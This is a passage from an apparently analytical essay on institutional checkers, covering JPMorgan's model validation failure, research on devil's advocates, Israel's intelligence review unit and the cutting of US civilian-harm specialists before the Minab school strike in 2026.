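If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet should have given a change of about 9.5% but gave about 4.8%. Every change came out at half its proper size, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The task force could not tell how much this error had contributed to the halving of the VaR, partly because it was unclear whether the mistake affected every instrument in the portfolio, and the new model also differed from the old one in its method.

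The halved risk estimate should have prompted more questions in any case. The new model might have been right and the old one far too cautious, as the trader believed. But users won't challenge a result that solves their unit's most pressing problem, so someone else needed to check this one with unusual care.

In May the bank went back to the old model. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* describes the filing of 10 May, in which the bank restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

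### Whether refusing the model would have prevented the loss

The Senate investigators found that the face value of the portfolio's contracts had roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The lower VaR removed one obstacle to this growth, and the others did not stop the traders. Between January and April the investment office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times.

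Another of the bank's models estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions, and early in 2012 its estimate rose to $6.3 billion. The unit's senior market-risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since it described an extreme case and was not a forecast. It was still a reason to investigate, but the officer dismissed it, while the bank adopted the model that gave a more welcome answer.

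The reviewers had no power to stop trades, so if they had refused the new VaR model, the bank might have extended the temporary limit again. A refusal would still have been useful, because executives who wanted the traders to continue would have had to raise the limit after seeing a figure of $132 million.

The regulators' three conditions were incentives, competence and influence. The reviewers did not work for the traders, so their incentives looked sound on paper. They were competent enough to identify the spreadsheet problem, though not the formula error. They had the formal authority to refuse approval, but the regulators' idea of influence also included support from senior managers. That support was probably weaker, because the managers had already told one another how the model would help them.

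### Evidence from other banks

JPMorgan's case is famous because it went wrong. When a validator rejects a bad model, nobody measures the loss this prevents, so well-known failures make the role look less effective than it is.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) avoided this problem in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by comparing 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They built a risk management index from public filings. A company scores higher if, for example, its chief risk officer is a senior executive, if that officer is among its best-paid people or earns a lot relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee is experienced and meets often.

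Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. The study measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. These results support the regulators' emphasis on stature, and the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's is a clever measure of it.

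The study is weaker evidence that raising a risk officer's pay would make a particular bank safer. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so some of the safety attributed to the officer may come from the board. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but only something like an experiment could fully remove it. Their index also covers only the top of the risk function, so a bank could score well even if its validators, several levels down, approved whatever the traders sent them.

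*How Experts Gain Influence* (2013), by Anette Mikes, Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo, draws on five years of fieldwork in the risk functions of two large British banks. The risk managers' influence differed between the banks, and their formal position did not fully explain the difference. Mikes and colleagues attribute much of it to four habits: finding new problems to which they could apply their expertise, making tools that spread that expertise, working personally with people in the business, and translating technical findings for decision-makers.

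The tools mattered most when the risk managers stayed involved in using them. A report or scoring method that other managers could read gave the risk managers a regular place in decisions, and they could then revise it in response to feedback. But a tool that nobody else understood left them isolated. The Dutch intelligence officers likewise gained influence only once they gave managers something short enough to use.

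The study covers only two banks and, like Huising's study of safety officers, is better evidence about influence than about safety. The JPMorgan trader who wanted a new VaR model also understood how influential a tool could be.

### The replacement for SR 11-7 and its treatment of AI

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the principle of effective challenge. The people who provide this challenge should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

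The new text is looser in other respects. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. That is reasonable, since JPMorgan's separate review group did not guarantee a rigorous review, but it also gives validators weaker grounds for objecting when a bank wants to move them closer to the traders.

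The 2011 guidance already allowed banks to use a model before validation if, for instance, they had too little data to test it. The Federal Reserve now also accepts other reasons, for example "an urgent business need". Banks that use an unvalidated model should pay more attention to its limitations, explain them to the people involved and consider measures such as restricting its use. A trading unit that has exceeded its risk limit could easily describe its need as urgent, so the effect of this exception depends largely on who decides which needs are urgent.

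The new guidance applies to AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Both are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for them. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

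American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out the problems of AI, especially agents, on their own. A bank can choose to apply effective challenge to a chatbot, but a validator who wants to delay its launch can no longer cite guidance written for that purpose.

### Stop authority when the unit is profitable and in a hurry

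A checker with the authority to stop a model has the most power just before approval, when the unit needs a signature. At JPMorgan, the reviewers approved the model on the unit's promise to automate the spreadsheets. After that, the unit had little reason to do so, and the reviewers would have had to take a working model away from a busy trading operation to enforce their condition.

Approving a model with conditions is often sensible, because few models are perfect and a bank cannot stop work until they are. It is also the easiest way for a reviewer under pressure to avoid a quarrel. The harm from refusing a model is immediate and visible to everyone, especially if the unit made $400 million on a recent bet, whereas the harm from approving a flawed one is uncertain and may fall on somebody else months later.

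A bank could make the conditions of a model's approval harder to ignore by having the approval expire if they aren't met. If JPMorgan's approval had been set to expire after 60 days unless the unit automated the calculation, failing to automate it would have forced the unit to return to the reviewers at the end of March or stop using the model.

The bank could also have run both models for a while. The Federal Reserve and OCC had recommended testing the forecasts of both the old and the adjusted model against actual results before switching. If the old model's figure had stayed on the daily report and the limit had still applied to it, the traders would have gained nothing from hurrying the review. Executives would also have seen that the unit's reported risk had halved because of the change in model, not because the unit was taking half the risk.

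## Appointed devil's advocates in experiments and in Israeli military intelligence

A devil's advocate has to argue against whatever the group wants to believe, unlike JPMorgan's reviewers, who could approve a model or refuse it. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to test the case for each proposed saint. The devil's advocate might argue, for example, that the candidate's miracles were frauds. Companies and intelligence agencies later adopted the idea to keep groups from agreeing too quickly.

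Appointing a doubter is much easier than finding someone who really disagrees and is brave enough to say so. Psychologists have tested fairly directly whether an appointed doubter does as much good as a real one.

### Devil's advocates compared with consensus

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published a laboratory comparison of three ways for a group to work through a business problem. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. Devil's advocacy groups split in two. One half wrote recommendations and the other criticised them until the first half had a version both could accept. Dialectical inquiry groups also split, but their critics had to offer a rival plan based on opposite assumptions as well. Both methods that forced people to argue led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily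 and were keener to keep working together.

A follow-up study, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), suggests why. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Friendly discussion had apparently added little to what a typical member could have done alone. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and again the groups that had to argue made better decisions than the consensus groups.

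Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reports 52 studies of structured conflict methods over 50 years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Most of the groups in the experiments consisted of students, and Fjermestad complains that the experiments left out leadership. This is a serious gap, because a student playing devil's advocate doesn't have to contradict a boss whose mind is made up.

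De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse, so argument can't be assumed to help teams in general. Some of those teams may have been arguing because the work was going badly. In the 1986 experiment, though, the argument had a narrow purpose and a definite end. The procedure also guaranteed the critics a reply, which many checking specialists never get.

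### Devil's advocates compared with people who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could replace real disagreement. She describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. Each then read scripted messages that supposedly came from the other three. In some groups, the other three all agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with exactly the same arguments in both cases.

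Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and these covered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the view they already held, and the exercise seems to have made them more confident in it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether knowing the advocate's real opinion would help the group. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the researchers typing the same objections each time. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned one, or known to match it. Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

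Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more and better solutions. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, not even the one who sincerely held the view they argued and whose group knew it. That result is surprising because this advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been told to object.

Nemeth concludes that devil's advocates do not stimulate the thinking that leads to good decisions. This goes somewhat beyond her evidence, because she counted thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the advocates had no effect.

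However, other researchers have found the same ranking with different measures. *Productive conflict in group decision making*, a 2002 experiment, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and recorded whether they looked mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Real disagreement within the group did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups to choose between four job candidates and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members disagreed at the start chose better, even if no member had initially favoured the right candidate.

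These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Schweiger and his colleagues compared devil's advocates with agreement, while Nemeth compared them with sincere dissent, which a manager can't order. The groups in the 1986 study also had to revise the plan until the critics accepted it, whereas Nemeth's participants could read an objection and carry on as before.

Teams may also not have to choose between real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. The tendency to keep backing a losing option was weaker in groups that both disagreed at the start and had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave people who already had doubts an excuse to voice them.

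### Why an assigned objection carries less weight

An objection tells the listener something only if the speaker would probably have kept quiet had all been well. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds that the group is wrong, after the objection = odds before × (*a* / *b*)

Here *a* is the chance that the speaker objects if the group is wrong, and *b* is the chance that the speaker objects if the group is right. A devil's advocate objects every time, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the odds do not move. Suppose instead that a colleague would object 60% of the time when the group is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. The ratio is then 12, and a listener who had put the chance of a mistake at 2% should raise it to about 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

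A devil's advocate can still persuade people by telling them a fact they did not know. But a busy manager often can't check the facts and has to judge by who is worried and how often that person worries.

The formula does not explain Nemeth's strangest result, because everyone knew that one of her devil's advocates really held the view they argued. She suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they have no hope of changing that person's mind, and that a role-player does not show the courage of a real dissenter. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them against each other.

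Someone whose job is to check work, unlike a devil's advocate, does not have to object to it. The pharmacist on the intensive-care round let most orders pass, so each objection was informative. A specialist who checks AI should be equally free to say that an output is fine. Managers who judge these specialists by the number of objections they raise will turn them into devil's advocates.

### The Israeli review unit

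Israeli military intelligence has had an official devil's advocate for about half a century. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, after the intelligence directorate, Aman, had judged war unlikely. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, found that the country's leaders had been given only Aman's assessment. It wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to do more assessment of their own. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, the commission's report also led Aman to set up a review department. Its nickname is "Ipcha Mistabra", Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely".

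Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes a unit of experienced officers, known for original thinking, who criticised the papers of Aman's analysts and wrote papers arguing the opposite. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and all the main decision-makers. Kuperwasser adds that the analysts respected these officers and took their conclusions seriously. He had run Aman's research division, so he knew the arrangement well, but he was also judging how well his own division took criticism.

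The unit had less influence by 2023. A year after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, The Cipher Brief reported that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. With so few people, it could examine only a small part of what Aman produced.

The unit was also the easy part of the reform, because creating a small office inside Aman took nothing away from Aman, whereas building up rival assessors elsewhere did. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds that Israel has repeatedly reviewed its intelligence system after errors but adopted only some of the recommendations, which he blames on resistance inside the institutions and politicians' lack of resolve. The commission had wanted both the unit and the rival assessors, and nothing suggests that anyone kept the unit to avoid the rest of the reform. The outcome still resembles substitution, in that the checkers stayed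 while the larger repair remained unfinished.

### The warnings of September 2023

Early accounts of what Israel knew before 7 October should be treated with caution. Wyss (2024) notes in *The October 7 Attack* that analysts at first took several supposed facts at face value that later proved doubtful or false, including the claim that Israeli intelligence had received no warning at all.

The main account of the review unit's part is The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the television station Channel 12. The unit's head, whom the article does not name, argued that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel" because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He made this argument in notes to senior army and government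 decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and in person at Aman's yearly strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly discussion that the head of military intelligence attended on 27 September. The prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza.

All of this rests on a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had reason to show that they had seen it coming. His claim that his notes went to many people is more reliable than his account of what he meant by them. He gave exact dates for the notes, any of the recipients could have contradicted him, and The Cipher Brief also reports two assessments by the unit's chief that September. But "confrontation" could have meant another exchange of rockets, and the passages that Channel 12 quoted do not predict a mass raid on Israeli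 towns or give a date.

It is also hard to judge how much credit a unit that exists to contradict deserves for a correct warning, because after almost any surprise its files will contain a paper that predicted it. A fair judgement would require reading all its papers from, say, the previous ten years and counting how many of the dangers materialised. If the unit had predicted trouble in Gaza every autumn, commanders had some excuse for not changing their plans this time. But making the same argument four times in seven days was probably unusual even for a devil's advocate, and it should have suggested to his superiors that he believed it.

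His superiors did not act on it, although he had reached everyone he needed to, including the head of military intelligence. The army went on believing that it had deterred Hamas, and there is no public sign that anyone sent the officer a reasoned answer.

The army's own inquiry shows how strong the belief remained. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers explained away five warning signs on the night before the attack, partly by attributing them to Hamas's general worries. The army published these findings in February 2025 without drawing conclusions about individuals. No state commission of inquiry existed at that point, so the best official account was the army's account of its own failure.

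### A sincere warning that failed as well

Nemeth's experiments suggest that a sincere dissenter should have done better than the review unit, but one sincere dissenter also met with disbelief. In the weeks before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed senior intelligence officers to warn that a Hamas plan was no longer only on paper and that "the sword is coming". According to IDA, an American defence research institute, a lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

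Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer, possibly the same person, who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. Women who watched the border also reported suspicious activity near the fence, including attempts to knock out security cameras. Lawfare also reports that army sources gave a somewhat different version, in which Unit 8200 itself had failed to draw clear conclusions. That version may be true, or the army may have been shifting blame onto the junior people who had warned it.

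These people were clearly sincere, and their evidence was more specific than an argument about Saudi diplomacy, but they were junior. The participants in Nemeth's experiments were equals who had known one another for perhaps an hour, so her dissenter never had to contradict a superior. Sincerity may get an objection a fair hearing among equals but not be enough to get it through a chain of command.

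The analysts had the detailed evidence, but senior people read the review unit's work. An organisation with both groups should at least make sure they talk to each other.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model will argue for either side on request, so a listener has good reason to treat its objections as role-play. But it has no career to protect, and colleagues don't have to stay on good terms with it after a disagreement.

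In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups advice from an AI system and had a language model argue against either that advice or the group's majority. They found some evidence that arguing against the advice helped groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The devil's advocate usually didn't make the task feel much harder. Participants rated it more highly when they could argue back, which fits Nemeth's point that people want a real exchange.

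Another experiment put 96 people into groups of four, in which a member with little power disagreed with a more powerful majority. When a language model produced its own counterarguments, the discussion broadened and the atmosphere improved. When the model instead reworded the weaker member's objection and presented it anonymously, participants often felt less safe and less satisfied, perhaps because the others in such a small group could probably guess whose objection it was.

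Neither experiment compared a model's objection with the same objection from a sincere colleague, so it is unclear whether people give the model's less weight. Current models would argue better than those of 2024, but they could still argue as well against a correct answer as against a wrong one. In the first section's example, 10 of an AI system's 1,000 outputs were wrong. A second model told to challenge every output would produce 1,000 fluent objections, 990 of them to correct outputs, and the team would soon stop reading them. It would be more useful to let the second model stay silent and to measure how often its objections are correct.

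### The case for appointing someone anyway

Nemeth measured how an objection affected the people who heard it. Appointing a devil's advocate also affects whether anyone objects at all, which her experiments could not capture because an accomplice following a script risks nothing by objecting. In a real organisation, if nobody is appointed to object, probably nobody will. The head of the review unit could tell the head of military intelligence that the official view was wrong, and nobody could call it insubordination because it was his job.

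Even after the failure, Michael (2024) called this kind of supervision indispensable, though difficult, in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book on the unit's history. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation, offers some support. It evaluated 12 structured techniques for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including devil's advocacy. A standing unit at least ensures that someone does this work. American law requires analysts to use such techniques, yet about one in three of the 80 analysts the dissertation surveyed at a US agency said they never did.

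An organization can also use the post to hear from people who really disagree. The Catholic Church abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Although the Church decided his argument was irrelevant, it had heard a real critic instead of asking an admirer to pretend to be one. A review unit could likewise bring in the sergeant with the intercepts.

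A written objection also stays on file, so investigators can later see who knew what. But a checker who will be blamed for silence and never for a false alarm has a good reason to put everything in writing. Executives may also treat the file's existence as proof that they considered the other side.

Requiring a written reply would deal with some of this. Aman's research division could have been required to answer the note of 21 September by listing what it would expect to see if Hamas were preparing to attack. The officers on duty on the night of 6 October could then have compared the five signs they had with a list their own side had written two weeks earlier, before anyone needed to explain the signs away.

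## Civilian-harm specialists in US military commands

Israel's commanders kept their devil's advocate but did not act on his warnings. In the US military, senior commanders asked to keep the specialists who helped them avoid killing civilians, but the Pentagon's political leaders removed most of them. About a year later, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school.

### What the specialists did

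According to Just Security, the Pentagon published its plan for a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in August 2022, after damning press reports about botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan put teams into the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region (Central Command covers the Middle East) or in a field such as cyber warfare.

Civilian-harm specialists advised commanders, who made the decisions. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the specialists were supposed to map where civilians were before a strike and analyse the risks to them. Some also acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. Under the plan, red teams were meant to help the military avoid misidentifying targets, for example by mistaking a civilian building for a military one. After a strike, the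 specialists assessed reports of dead and injured civilians and passed on the lessons.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to run, opened in 2023 and supported the teams with training, research and data. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts, according to the Stimson Center (2024).

The Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that slow hiring and vague instructions had delayed the programme before it was cut. ("Department of War" has been a second official name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The programme's steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which tasks. A database of civilian harm was due to open in October 2025, although testers had found it unusable.

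The Pentagon also never set out to measure whether the specialists made a difference. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended performance goals for the programme, and the Pentagon disagreed. The inspector general's review gives no count of how often a specialist's objection changed a target. Without a measured result like the fall in injuries that ward pharmacists could cite, the civilian-harm specialists had to rely on commanders' opinions of them.

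### The poll of commanders

The commanders thought well of the specialists. Soon after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in early 2025, he asked the top commanders whether they would prefer to keep the programme running with 65% fewer staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Officials cited in ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) said he expected the commanders to share his view of the work as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality".

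Nine commanders chose the first option, a cut of nearly two-thirds. The other two, who oversaw nuclear weapons and cyber operations, declined all three options and asked to keep the full programme. ProPublica describes every commander as having rebuffed Hegseth. That slightly overstates the resistance of the nine who accepted the cut, though Hegseth had not offered them the option of leaving the programme alone.

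Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine to function. A 65% cut, applied evenly, would have left it with five or six. Its leaders warned in one memo that shrinking the team would make American attacks less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification". In another, they wrote that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

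This was a shrewd way to defend a checking post because it used the sceptic's own measure of success. Scientists follow safety rules more reliably when the hazard also threatens their experiments. Similarly, the commanders seem to have valued the specialists because a missile that hits the wrong building also misses its intended target. Officials at the commands and on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, told the inspector general that such mistakes waste munitions and keep staff from their usual duties.

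These memos were arguments in a budget dispute, so they may overstate how closely commanders listened to the specialists day to day. But officers who found the specialists a nuisance could have agreed with Hegseth, so the memos are still some evidence that commanders valued the specialists' work.

### Cuts without an announced decision

In February 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the Army each proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, and in June it published budget estimates that eliminated posts across the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision about the programme.

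Officials lower down could see that the programme was likely to be cut. One command had given up most of its specialists and their work by March 2025, an official there told the inspector general. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped funding the database and the red-teaming instructors, and the steering committee stopped meeting. A leader can therefore get rid of checkers without ordering it, by leaving their future in doubt until other managers reassign them.

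*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine (seven civilians and two members of the military) by the end of the year. ProPublica's sources said that staff across the whole programme fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

The figures for Central Command are harder to reconcile. ProPublica reports that a team of 16 was cut to one. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), senators wrote that a team of ten was cut to "only one full time staff". Senator Mark Kelly also said "ten down to one" to Central Command's chief at a hearing, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. The team may have had 16 posts but only ten people in them, or some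 people may have left before the ten were counted. Allam's article, as reprinted by Talking Points Memo, adds that the Pentagon refilled "a handful" of the lost posts for the Iran campaign. Most likely, Central Command was left with one full-time specialist and got some temporary help as the war approached. By either count, it lost at least nine-tenths of its permanent team.

### The Pentagon's reasons

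Hegseth told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement." The officers who ran the operations had told him that checks on targets helped, though his position would make sense if those checks got soldiers killed or let enemies escape.

The Army, the only service that wanted to close the programme entirely, called it redundant. This objection has some merit, because American forces already had a legal duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions, and the inspector general found in 2021 that Central Command followed its procedures for choosing targets. But the Pentagon drew up the 2022 plan after nine official studies of civilian harm and related failures, so following the procedures had evidently not been enough.

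Money was also a stated reason for the cuts. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that the Army had dropped red-team training because of funding constraints. An Army official quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) described the centre's absorption into other offices as streamlining, while another official called it "strategic sidelining". The whole programme cost around $80 million a year. That is about a quarter of 1% of the $33.4 billion spent on the first four months of the Iran war, by the Pentagon's estimate in the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

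The Pentagon could not legally close the centre, because Congress did not repeal the law. Wes Bryant, who was the centre's chief of harm assessments, told Turse that the Pentagon kept a remnant of the centre so that it could claim to obey the law. Bryant has reason to be bitter, because he lost his job after objecting to the cuts, but a serving defence official agreed entirely with his comments when Turse asked about them.

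Official correspondence partly supports his account. In December 2025 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote to the inspector general that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had dedicated full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the centre specific tasks, and asked how it would carry them out. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the senior Democrat on a House committee told the Army secretary at a hearing that defunding the work was illegal.

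After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian casualties to Southern Command, which ran the operation. Airwars found that the command had no way to receive the reports, and the Pentagon told the group to send them to the centre. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), which describes this episode, quotes Bryant as saying that the centre had no view of investigations or operations. An organisation can still use a checking post in that condition to receive complaints and to show that the post exists.

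### Maven

As the specialists were leaving, the military was relying more on software to find targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

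"Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that it displayed one that analysts had listed years earlier. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide on each strike.

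Advocates of the system argue that it makes strikes more accurate and less harmful. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for this. But the United States has also been bombing more countries, so the rise in civilian deaths is not evidence that AI made things worse.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran, according to Airwars (2026). Two American officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). President Trump had blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

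The school stood next to, or arguably inside, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Washington Post (2026) established from satellite images that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The compound was believed to be a naval base, and the New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. This may explain why nobody had updated the entry in about ten years.

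The Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays a CNN report. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous, and the official findings could still change this account.

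Reported death tolls range from at least 157 (Airwars) to 182. The Intercept reported at least 175 in March. Iranian authorities first put the total at 168, according to Amnesty International (2026), and the judiciary's news agency said that these included at least 110 children, though its count of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Iranian state media have since reported 168 children and 14 adults. The most likely explanation is that people repeating the original total of 168 mistook it for the number of children. In all the accounts, most of the dead were children.

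### Reviews after the strike

The American military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its target. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reported that the military finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, but nobody had ordered the third by early July.

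An American official told Cohen that the military had opened an independent investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, which was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted his findings in April, and the official said that Central Command then needed longer because the failures went back years. This is a reasonable defence of the missing stage, but a weaker one of how Central Command handled the evidence. Cohen's sources said that it let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders went on bombing Iran without that information.

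The sources suggested another motive for not asking the Defense Intelligence Agency to review Minab. In 2025, a third-stage review by the agency had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. Outsiders can't prove that this is why no one requested a review of Minab, but it would have given any officer a reason to hesitate.

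More than 120 days after the strike on a school in Iran, there was still no final account of it (Associated Press, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not published them by late September.

### Whether the specialists would have caught the mistake

Several Democratic senators suspect that the cuts contributed to the deaths in Minab. Their letter states that the Pentagon took specialists out of the teams that develop targets. A specialist whose job was to map where civilians are would have had a fair chance of noticing a playground. Central Command had warned in writing about this kind of error.

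A specialist could also have told commanders more than the alerts did. The alerts warned that intelligence was old, apparently for a number of targets in Iran, and a commander in a hurry might treat such a warning as routine. It is much harder to ignore a specialist who says that a particular target is a school. Doctors likewise dismiss most drug alerts but accept nearly everything a pharmacist on the ward round suggests.

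On the other hand, the entry had been wrong since about 2016 and was still wrong after the programme's best-staffed period in 2024. The specialists may never have looked at it, for the same reason that the intelligence agency had not. They would also have had too many strikes to check. By mid-May American forces had made more than 13,600. If most of these came before the ceasefire of 7 April, that is about 350 a day, or more than 20 a day for each member of a 16-person team. The specialists could have carefully checked only targets that planners had listed before the war, and only some of those.

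Most importantly, the commanders had a correct warning in time and went ahead anyway, so extra specialists would have saved the school only if commanders had heeded their warnings more readily than the software's. The same officers praised the programme, which suggests that they might have, but a defence official told Turse that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

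Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. This is more plausible than any claim that it would have saved a particular building, because a team that fails to identify one school may identify the next. It is still the judgement of people close to the work. In the spring of 2025, as the specialists were leaving, American strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, but most of them died in two strikes, too few to establish a trend.

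### Whether AI caused it

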